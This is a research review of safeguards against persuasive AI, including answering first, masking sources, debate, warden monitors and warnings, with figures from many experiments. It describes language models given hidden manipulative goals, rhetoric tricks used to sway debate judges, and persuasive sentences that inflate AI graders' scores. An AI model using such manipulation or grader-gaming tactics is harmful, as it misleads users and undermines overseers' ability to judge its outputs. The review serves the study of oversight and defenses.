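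In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If someone who rated their confidence 2 had a 50% chance of switching, someone who rated it 4 would have about a 25% chance.

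This would be good protection if confident people were usually right, but only 37% of the first answers were right and average confidence was 3.66, so many people were confidently wrong. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy to about 50%. The AI's explanation then made people more confident but no more accurate, which suggests that a judge should also record her confidence before reading the explanation.

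### What answering first costs

Answering first doesn't always take longer. Both groups in Fogliato and colleagues' study averaged about 190 seconds per image. In Everett and colleagues' trial, once the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, physicians who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case. At that rate, an overseer checking 200 answers would need about five extra hours.

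Time pressure may also change which order works better. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays with access to a language model at different stages. Late access worked best when they had plenty of time, but access from the start helped when they were rushed. A first answer produced in a hurry may be too poor to be worth defending.

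People may also dislike having to think first. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI as less useful. But nearly all of Everett and colleagues' physicians enjoyed using the system, whether they or the AI answered first, so a well-designed tool may avoid this problem.

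The benefit may also depend on how much people enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues found that, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoyed such thought. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. An overseer who ignored this trait when picking a panel could overestimate how much protection the rule gave.

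### Advisers that want to win

Most of the advisers in these studies weren't designed to persuade. They made a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and their mistakes were either accidental or ones that researchers had planted. Wang and colleagues' altered summaries were closer to persuasion but couldn't respond to a reader's doubts.

Answering first might help more when the adviser is a persuader, because its advice is less likely to be right. In consultancy with randomly assigned answers, the advice is right half the time. If answering first still gained 4 points when the advice was wrong and lost 2 when it was right, as it did for the radiologists, it would raise overall accuracy by one point. But the radiologists saw flags on an X-ray, and a persuader that argues at length could easily be harder to resist.

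*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing had apparently not been tested against manipulative AI in multi-turn conversations. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In a conversation, a persuader can also find out the judge's first answer. If she tells the system that she chose "existing market" because she remembers Concorde, it can concentrate on making her doubt that memory. She could give her answer to a colleague instead. If she later switched to "exploratory research", the colleague could ask what had changed her mind, and check the budget figure if she mentioned it.

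## Does hiding the source or removing the rhetoric help?

A judge who answers first still sees everything the AI system sends her afterwards. Masking hides some of this, either the source of an argument or features of its form. If the supersonic panel knew that "exploratory research" came from a famous company's newest model, they might believe the invented budget figure for that reason alone, and hiding the model's name would prevent this. But if the figure impressed them because it came in four pages of confident technical prose, hiding the name wouldn't help, and somebody would have to rewrite the answer.

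### Famous and unknown authors

Much of the evidence on hiding sources comes from scientific peer review. In the experiment reported in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the same manuscript. Its two authors, who worked at the same institute, were the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

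| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name can't have affected who agreed to take part. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions.

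The experiment can't show which reviewers were right, because nobody knows how good the manuscript was. It also used a single manuscript and an extreme contrast in fame. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and found little sign that the status of the author's country or university affected their ratings (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*).

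A computer science conference tested less extreme differences on real submissions, assigning each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 30% chance to 47%.

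To separate reputation from quality, Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the blind reviewers' average score. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, object that this measure is noisy, since blind reviewers often disagreed. If top companies do submit better papers, noisy scores capture only part of their advantage, and the analysis attributes the rest to the company's name. In simulations without any bias, the test could report bias half the time or more, when it was supposed to do so at most 5% of the time. The reviewers may still have been biased, but the criticism makes the size of the effect doubtful.

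In *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS), Hilda Bastian reviews ten randomised trials of hiding authors' names from peer reviewers, most of which found no effect. The largest, with 1,432 manuscripts at an ecology journal, found that hiding names reduced the advantage of authors from highly developed or English-speaking countries. But the researchers were editors of the journal, and Bastian could find no analysis plan from before the trial. In the trial's first two years, 53% of the reviewers who weren't told the authors' names guessed whose work they were reading.

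Some indirect evidence also bears on whether masking makes verdicts more accurate. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. The most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. Papers rejected under the new rule were later cited less than those rejected under the old one, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at recognising weak work. But the rule changed for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain these results.

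### Blind auditions

Orchestras hide identities more thoroughly than journals do. Candidates play behind a screen, and some orchestras lay a carpet so that footsteps don't reveal that a candidate is a woman. Without a carpet, the personnel manager may ask her to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself.

*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) used the records of eight American orchestras to compare how the same musicians did in auditions with and without a screen. The table shows how much the screen changed a woman's chance of advancing relative to a man's, in percentage points.

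| Round | Effect of the screen | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary, with a semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 |

All four results are within about two standard errors of zero, the usual margin of uncertainty, so they are compatible with no effect. The large figure for finals depends on just 67 performances by musicians who had reached finals of both kinds. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the reversed effect in semifinals, but thought the evidence as a whole favoured the screen.

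The study became famous anyway, and the criticism came much later. According to Reason's *Junk science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the results "not very impressive at all". The article also mentions a large randomised study by the Australian government with contrary results. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that the effect across all rounds on who was finally hired was about one percentage point and not statistically significant. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) replies that noisy data don't prove that screens had no effect or that orchestras didn't discriminate. That is true, but the auditions are still weak evidence for masking.

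### Sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners can't work without any context, so some laboratories control when they receive it, a practice called sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version in which examiners receive only information relevant to their task and always begin with the evidence itself. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed letter before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. Examiners then receive further information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items.

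There is a formal test of relevance in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. If E is the evidence, H a hypothesis and C a piece of context, then C is relevant when, for at least one of the competing hypotheses,

P(E | H, C) ≠ P(E | H)

A fingerprint examiner should know that a print came from a curved surface, because the curve changes how a matching print would look. The suspect's criminal record doesn't affect how the print looks, and only makes guilt seem more likely before the examiner has looked at anything.

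A court may still want to consider such information, but it should count it only once. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness identified the suspect. The court hears the eyewitness and then a DNA result that the identification has already influenced.

Even when people see the evidence first, it may not decide their verdict. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues gave 252 people who work in death investigation the same autopsy photographs of four gunshot deaths, with background stories that suggested either suicide or homicide. With the suicide stories, participants reached 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide; with the homicide stories, they reached 10 and 181.

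Some participants gave a verdict on the photographs before they read the story. In one case, 22 of them said homicide and 2 said suicide. After reading the suicide story, 3 said homicide and 28 said suicide.

They may have had good reason to change their minds. In one version of that case, police officers lost sight of an armed woman and then heard a single shot. In the other, the officers opened fire as she began to raise her gun. Many participants also skipped questions. But the early verdicts show what participants concluded from the photographs alone, and that record would help anyone who later doubted the story.

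Protocols could also reveal an AI system's stated confidence late in the deliberation. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought two faces looked more alike when told the software had scored them as similar, although the scores were random.

### Rhetoric in AI debates

Hiding the names of two AI debaters doesn't remove their rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, measured how much rhetoric can sway human judges. Two language models debated who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each presented facts from the story, made its case and then rebutted the other's. The models could interpret the evidence as they liked but were instructed not to invent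 any.

The researchers made a plain version of the debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which changed where the speech returned to earlier information, to fix a first impression in the judge's mind
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a claim that the opponent had not made
- jargon, which made the speech sound technical or legal without adding substance
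- verbosity, which made the speech longer

They applied each technique to each side in two versions, giving 16 manipulated debates per story and 68 debates in all. The other side's speeches and the facts of the case stayed the same.

Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for the right answer. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, one would win about 59% of the time when it used a technique and about 41% when its opponent did. The techniques could help either side, including the one that was wrong.

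The estimates for the four techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if the manipulation won over at least one judge and put off none. They regenerated the rest. The average therefore probably overstates the effect of untested rhetoric, although a persuader could screen its own arguments in the same way.

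The manipulations also changed content, not just style. The longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, which a judge may properly count, and adding a fallacy makes the reasoning worse. Adding jargon comes closest to testing style alone, but its effect is uncertain.

Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing manipulation may protect people, but participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

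Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of rhetoric, but speaking order may not have caused it. Two stories always began with the truth and two with the falsehood, and the first two may have been easier to solve. Overall, judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two suspects. Rhetoric might matter less in debates that give judges more help.

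Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because better judges prefer physical evidence, but it would be easy to test whether telling people to look for it helps.

### Rhetoric and AI judges

Statements that have nothing to do with the question can sway AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems and had 14 language models score them from 0 to 5. One sentence claimed that an expert had validated the solution, and another appealed to the effort that had gone into it. The most damaging technique was telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. In a detailed analysis of four of the models, this raised the average score in 22 of 24 comparisons,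 by about 3.6% in those 22. Appeals to pity raised it in only 7.

Larger models weren't much safer, and warning the judges about persuasion only partly helped. These models are now old, and the effects of persuasion were small compared with the judges' failure to notice mistakes. One of the larger models gave wrong solutions to one set of problems an average score of 3.51 out of 5 without persuasion, and 3.69 with the appeal to consistency. Deleting the persuasive sentences would only have brought the average back to 3.51.

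### Ways to take the style out

Removing rhetoric from a real argument is harder than deleting a sentence. One approach leaves the text alone and corrects the verdicts afterwards. If many judges have compared answers from systems A and B, an analyst can fit a model such as

log odds that A wins = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

where γ measures how much extra length attracts votes. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, its answers are 200 words longer on average, and every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log odds. A's log odds of winning are about 0.4, and length accounts for all of it. Between answers of equal length, A would win about half the time.

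*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) applied a correction of this kind to a benchmark with an AI judge. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those from human votes on a public website rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Analysts can add terms for headings, lists and bold text in the same way. But an answer may be longer because it contains more evidence, and the correction would penalise it for being better. The correction also works only on averages, so the supersonic panel can't use it to find out whether length swayed their verdict on one question.

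In a neutral paraphrase, someone rewrites both answers in the same plain tone and at similar length before the judges read them, so "a landmark federal programme that leaves no room for doubt" becomes "a federal research programme". This can remove information, because tone sometimes carries it. If one system writes "possibly" and the other "certainly", removing both words hides a real difference between their claims.

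An argument outline removes nearly all the prose and lists each claim with its evidence and the step that connects them. The case for "exploratory research" would look like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The policy amounted to exploratory research |
| Evidence | The government funded a research programme |
| Source | None given |
| Connecting step | Funding research means that no market existed |

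The outline makes it obvious that the budget figure has no source and that the connecting step is weak. But judges who don't know the subject may need the explanations that an outline leaves out.

Liu and colleagues' plain debates give a rough idea of how much rewriting could help human judges. A perfect rewriter would turn each manipulated speech back into the plain one and remove the whole 8.6-point shift. A real one would probably remove less, because it would have to recognise the fallacies and decide whether an extra reason was padding. Researchers could test this by giving some people the manipulated debates and others rewritten versions.

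### When the facts do the persuading

Even a perfect paraphrase keeps the factual claims, which may account for much of an argument's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues. The most effective of the eight strategies they gave the models was to supply as much information as possible, which moved opinions 27% more than a basic instruction to persuade. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Methods that increased the models' persuasiveness also tended to reduce their accuracy.

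People may treat political opinions differently from questions with a right answer. But if the finding carries over, plain prose with the same invented figures could persuade the supersonic panel almost as well as eloquent prose. An outline might even make things worse, because a column of twenty claims looks like a lot of evidence, but it also lets the judges count the claims, pick a few and check them.

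### What masking hides from the judges

A source's record is also evidence. If one AI system invents a tenth of its figures and another invents half, a judge who doesn't know which one wrote an answer can't tell how urgently to check it. The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study could defend themselves similarly, since a Nobel laureate's paper may well be more likely to be sound.

That is a good reason to use the record, but the judges don't all have to see it. Suppose a system's record on similar questions makes its answer four times as likely to be right as wrong, and its argument on this question adds nothing. Five judges who know the record would each put the odds at 4 to 1. A developer who treated their verdicts as independent evidence would multiply the odds and get 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the judges had worked without the record, the developer could have counted it once at the end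 and got 4 to 1.

The organiser could also show judges the source's track record after they have written down a first verdict, as in sequential unmasking. This should be a measured record, such as the share of the system's earlier figures that turned out to be real, because a famous name can attract more trust than past accuracy justifies. The organiser needs to know the source all along to do this. Otherwise, judges could treat a system that invented a budget figure last week as if it had a clean record.

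Judges may be the wrong people to decide what to mask. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) asked 798 people with hiring experience what they wanted to know about job applicants. Participants requested potentially biasing details, such as a name or photograph, 33% of the time for themselves but 21% when choosing for someone else. They also requested fewer of these details when they had to ask for each item than when they had to opt out of seeing it. About nine in ten asked for useful information, such as work experience, under either arrangement.

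Rewriting the arguments gives someone even more power than hiding the names. A rewriter who favours "exploratory research" could leave out the airline timetable as a minor detail, and the panel would never know about it. An AI rewriter could do this across thousands of cases. It could also do damage by repairing a bad argument while tidying the prose.

The organiser can limit the rewriter's power by not revealing which answer the developer prefers and by giving the rewriter the same instructions for both sides. Each debater could check that the rewrite kept its evidence. After recording her verdict, a judge could compare a random sample of rewrites with the originals.

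## Which rules have been tested on people facing a persuasive AI?

Masking requires someone between the judge and the persuader, but most people who consult an AI system deal with it directly. In 2026, several teams ran experiments in which people faced a language model instructed to persuade them, and tested whether debate, a second model that watches the conversation, or warnings about persuasion would protect them. Hardly any of the older protocols has been tested this way.

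### Debate against a single advocate

The supersonic question comes from the most detailed of these experiments. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false statement that fitted a misconception about the whole subject. For example, "exploratory research" fits the mistaken belief that supersonic aircraft never existed.

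The 507 participants weren't experts and were told not to look anything up. About half started with the right general belief about their subject and half with the misconception, so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions.

Each participant chose one of the two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy over three rounds while it defended the statement the researchers had assigned it, whether it was true or false. All participants then chose again.

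| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about as many for the worse as for the better, as one would expect if people believed an advocate who was wrong half the time. It also raised confidence the most, so judging the two methods by how sure people felt afterwards would have favoured the wrong one.

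The difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance with groups of this size. The switches are more convincing evidence, because only four of the 38 people who started out right changed their answer, and many more would be expected to if debate had merely unsettled people.

Debate raised accuracy most among people who began with the misconception, from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among the others. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the first group was still wrong more often than right. Even on a topic as obscure as 1970s aviation policy, a debate between two copies of a capable model, one of them arguing for the truth, didn't fully correct a mistaken belief.

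Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Someone who had read about supersonic policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered the question they had read about. The result wasn't significantly better than guessing, so it doesn't establish that they had learned something about the subject as a whole.

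People who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Among debate participants and people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those with confidence of at least 75. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but the consultancy results are a reason not to use the same rule when only one side has spoken.

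Because every participant answered before encountering the AI, the experiment can't show whether answering first protects people. But answering first isn't enough, since 18 of the 41 people in the consultancy condition who had recorded the right answer gave it up.

### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also studied groups of judges. In one condition, 127 people each read a debate and gave a verdict, then joined an online chat of two to four participants for three to ten minutes. A coordinator from the research team used neutral, prewritten messages to encourage everyone to take part, and participants did not have to agree.

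Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The judges may have had little to tell each other because they had all read the same debate, unlike groups in a hidden profile task, where each member has some information the others lack. The judges might have gained more if each had checked a different source first.

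In a second version, one person discussed the question with two language models, which argued for opposite answers. Participants didn't know what they were talking to. Their accuracy went from 54.3% before the discussion to 57.1% after it, which was not a significant change.

The best result in the study, 65.3%, came from weighting votes by confidence. If two judges favour "exploratory research" with confidence of 40 and 30, and a third favours "existing market" with confidence of 90, "existing market" wins the weighted vote by 90 to 70, although it would lose a simple majority vote.

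The researchers simulated these votes by sorting 216 people from the debate experiments into 72 groups of three after the fact, with each group made up of people who had read the same debate. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups (62.5%), up from 43.1% before it, and a weighted majority was right in 47 (65.3%), up from 45.8%. Both improvements were significant, but weighted voting beat simple voting by only two groups.

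The 65.3% for voting counts groups and the 62.2% for discussion counts individuals, so the difference doesn't show that voting beats discussion. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a right majority about 63% of the time, which is close to the voting result. The people who talked could also have voted at the end, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison. A cautious reading is that discussion took time and added no visible accuracy, while voting takes almost no time.

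A group's accuracy depended far more on its members' starting beliefs than on how their votes were counted. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time in the 36 groups where most members started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time in the 36 where most started with the misconception. Voting can't remove the correlated errors that come from a shared misconception, and here those errors were present before the persuader wrote anything.

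### Panels of AI judges

Developers would like to use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues therefore ran similar comparisons on panels of language models. The models had already learned most of the facts, so the researchers instructed each one to hold either the right general belief or the misconception. They set up panels in which one side outnumbered the other by one.

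Requiring a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels that had started with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from about 93% to 82%. When the copies could discuss the question without having to agree, accuracy hardly changed.

The judges who changed their answer were usually outnumbered. Under forced consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5% of the time. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. Judges in the minority read more arguments for the other side, so ordinary persuasion could explain some of this. But in panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answer more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%), which is hard to explain if the better argument was winning.

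Discussion clearly helped only the panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, each judge with its own invented personality, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In those panels, minority judges who were wrong gave way to the majority more often than those who were right. Panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse, but not significantly. Sharing answers also didn't help copies of one model in Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personalities at the same time, so their experiment can't show which kind of diversity was responsible for the improvement.

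These results are hard to apply elsewhere because the models' beliefs were artificial. The models were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

Without assigned beliefs, debate had mixed effects on single judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though its drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who has shown that debate helps human judges can't assume it will help the cheaper models that replace them.

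### A second model that watches the conversation

Wachowiak and colleagues gave the user a private adviser, rather than giving the persuader an opponent as debate does. Their "warden" is a language model that reads the conversation as it happens. After each message from the assistant, it either sends the user a short note with one recommendation or sends nothing. It can't block anything, and it has no access to the assistant's private reasoning.

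Each of the 120 participants went through four scenarios: hiring a candidate, choosing an investment, choosing a business plan to pitch, and deciding which files a coding assistant could open. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the four, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Half of the design included a warden.

The warden cut the manipulative assistant's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files, 38 for the pitch and only 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant. Manipulation was probably harder to recognise in the hiring scenario because an honest consultant also points out a candidate's weaknesses.

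The notes often gave specific information or advice as well as a warning. One told an investor that the broker was playing down expected returns, and advised sticking to the investor's own calculations. Another pointed out that a website project didn't require access to the user's whole home directory. Participants may therefore have benefited from a correct second opinion, whether or not it mentioned manipulation. The experiment had no condition with an ordinary second adviser, which would have separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of a second opinion.

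In tests with simulated users, played by language models, manipulative assistants succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain itself than when it could only send a notice of risk. Explanations seem to matter, but the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

Wardens also object to honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points when a warden was present. Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. If 5 assistants out of 100 were manipulative, these figures suggest that a warden would prevent about two bad decisions and about eight good ones. It would prevent more bad decisions than good ones only if at least a fifth of assistants were manipulative.

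That calculation gives every mistake equal weight, but some were more serious than others. In the file scenario, people who heeded a false alarm typically offered something narrower, such as pasting in the text the assistant needed. That is a small inconvenience compared with handing over every personal file to a manipulative assistant. In the investment scenario, by contrast, the warden sometimes flagged honest advice about expected returns as a trick.

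The warden in the study with people was an older and weaker model than the assistant it monitored. In the simulations, manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as themselves. If a weak warden also worked nearly as well as a strong one for people, overseers could use wardens less capable than the systems they monitor, as they expect to have to do.

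### Labels and live alerts

People's ability to detect manipulation limits how well any such safeguard can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI agent that secretly promoted a harmful belief. For instance, the agent might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

About half of the participants saw labels on the agent's messages from its third reply onwards. Each label named the kind of pressure the agent was applying (emotional, cognitive or social), and participants could click it for an explanation. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with labels.

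The labels were so accurate because they came from the agent itself, which had to choose and record a tactic before each reply. The interface then displayed that tactic. A real persuader would not disclose its tactics this way. When Smith and colleagues tried to label messages from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The 12-point difference therefore shows what nearly perfect detection could achieve. The experiment also had no honest agent, so it can't show how people would react to false alarms.

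*AI Watchdog* tested a manipulation detector on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot manipulated them at ten set points, for example by flattering them or by praising one hotel and barely describing another. A separate model checked each message, and a cartoon dog on the screen barked when the model found something suspicious. The detector's results differed from the experimenters' script on about a fifth of the messages.

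| Protection | Manipulative recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert differed significantly from no protection. Half of the unprotected participants chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour, compared with 13% of those who got this alert.

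The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best, since cognitive forcing had helped people resist mistaken advice in other studies. With 30 people in each condition, the compulsory reply and the plain alert didn't differ significantly, so the results can't show that the reply works worse. But they also give no reason to require the extra effort from judges. The reply came after the manipulative message, so the study didn't test answering before seeing advice.

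Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissable alert changed what people chose but didn't lead them to flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. Asking judges whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor way to test whether a protection works.

### Warnings before the conversation

A warning shown in advance needs no detector. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that tested such a warning. The general warning explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their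 minds.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced its influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people, and the general warning reduced its influence by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

Some participants in the second experiment also saw a specific warning that told them which answer the model would push them toward. This reduced the model's influence by 3.5 points. The difference between the two warnings' effects was negligible, so people apparently gained little from being told the answer. They may have quickly worked it out for themselves.

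Warnings clearly helped people resist persuasion, but the estimated size of the effect depends on how the results are pooled. Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) when they calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then combined the percentages. When they combined the raw points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which people without a warning moved on average, although that average is very uncertain.

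The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but trust in AI isn't the same as willingness to accept a good argument. The questions were political, with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the model usually argued against the participant's existing view. The results don't show whether people who changed their views less ended up with better opinions.

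Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people saw either a notice that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive purpose or an otherwise identical notice without that information. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. People who saw it also argued back more in their minds and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative.

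*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a more demanding approach, in which people role-played a language model going through its training. They later had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI, which would reduce a 50% chance of giving in to about 37%. Yet they tended to rate the AI as more persuasive than untrained people did, perhaps because they had become better at noticing its attempts to persuade them.

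### How far the results are comparable

Debate, the warden and the advance warning each worked in some sense, but the experiments measured different things.

| | Carro and colleagues | Wachowiak and colleagues | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Debate | Warden | Advance warning |
| Task | Pick the true statement | Make a practical decision | Give a political opinion |
| Main effect | Right verdicts rose by 16 points | Manipulation succeeded 35 points less often | Opinions changed about half as much |
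| Effect on good advice | 4 of 38 people who were right switched | Honest assistant succeeded 8.6 points less often | Not measured |
| Stakes | None beyond pay for taking part | Imaginary jobs, files and investments | Opinions, plus a choice of charity in one experiment |
| Did the persuader know of the protection? | It knew it had an opponent | No | Apparently not |

The warden and debate were tested under different conditions, so the warden's 35-point gain doesn't show that it works twice as well. Unprotected users in the warden study usually fell for the manipulation, which left a lot of room for improvement, and they had information in front of them that pointed to the better option. The judges in Carro and colleagues' debate study had to decide a factual question with no sources except the debaters.

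The stakes were low in all of these studies. Investors who chose the poor fund lost nothing, and jurors weighing AI arguments were paid the same even if they answered the supersonic policy question wrong. People with something to lose might check more carefully, or they might rely more on whoever sounds knowledgeable, as Baron and colleagues' subjects did when the task was difficult and a reward depended on it.

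Only the debaters had any information about the defence they faced. They had the rules, which provided for an opponent to contradict them, but no information about what the judges already believed. The manipulative assistant in the warden study had no information about the warden and no access to its notes, so its only clue was a user's sudden suspicion. None of these persuaders had trained against the protection.

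### Protocols without such a test

Carro and colleagues' experiment is also the only one of these in which judges faced an AI persuader and then talked to each other. The rest tested people one at a time, so they leave out influence among judges entirely. No experiment appears to have tested the following protocols on people facing a persuasive AI, though some came close:

- **Answering first.** Participants in several of these experiments recorded an opinion beforehand, but always in every condition. Adding a group to the consultancy experiment that gave no first answer would fill this gap cheaply.
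- **Delphi and the nominal group technique.** Their tests used forecasts, factual questions and published research, with nobody trying to mislead the panel.
- **Deliberative polling.** In *DeliberationBench*, people discussed policies with a chatbot, but they did so alone.
- **Devil's advocacy.** In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages in 12 small groups. The pressure in those groups came from senior members, with no persuader outside the group. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the AI advice wasn't designed to persuade.
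- **Analysis of competing hypotheses.** Its experiments involved unreliable informants at most, and no persuader who could reply.
- **Criteria fixed in advance.** The evidence comes from judgments of job applicants and scientific studies.
- **Masking.** Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding rhetoric to a debate, but not of having a rewriter remove it.

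## Do the rules hold against a persuader that knows them?

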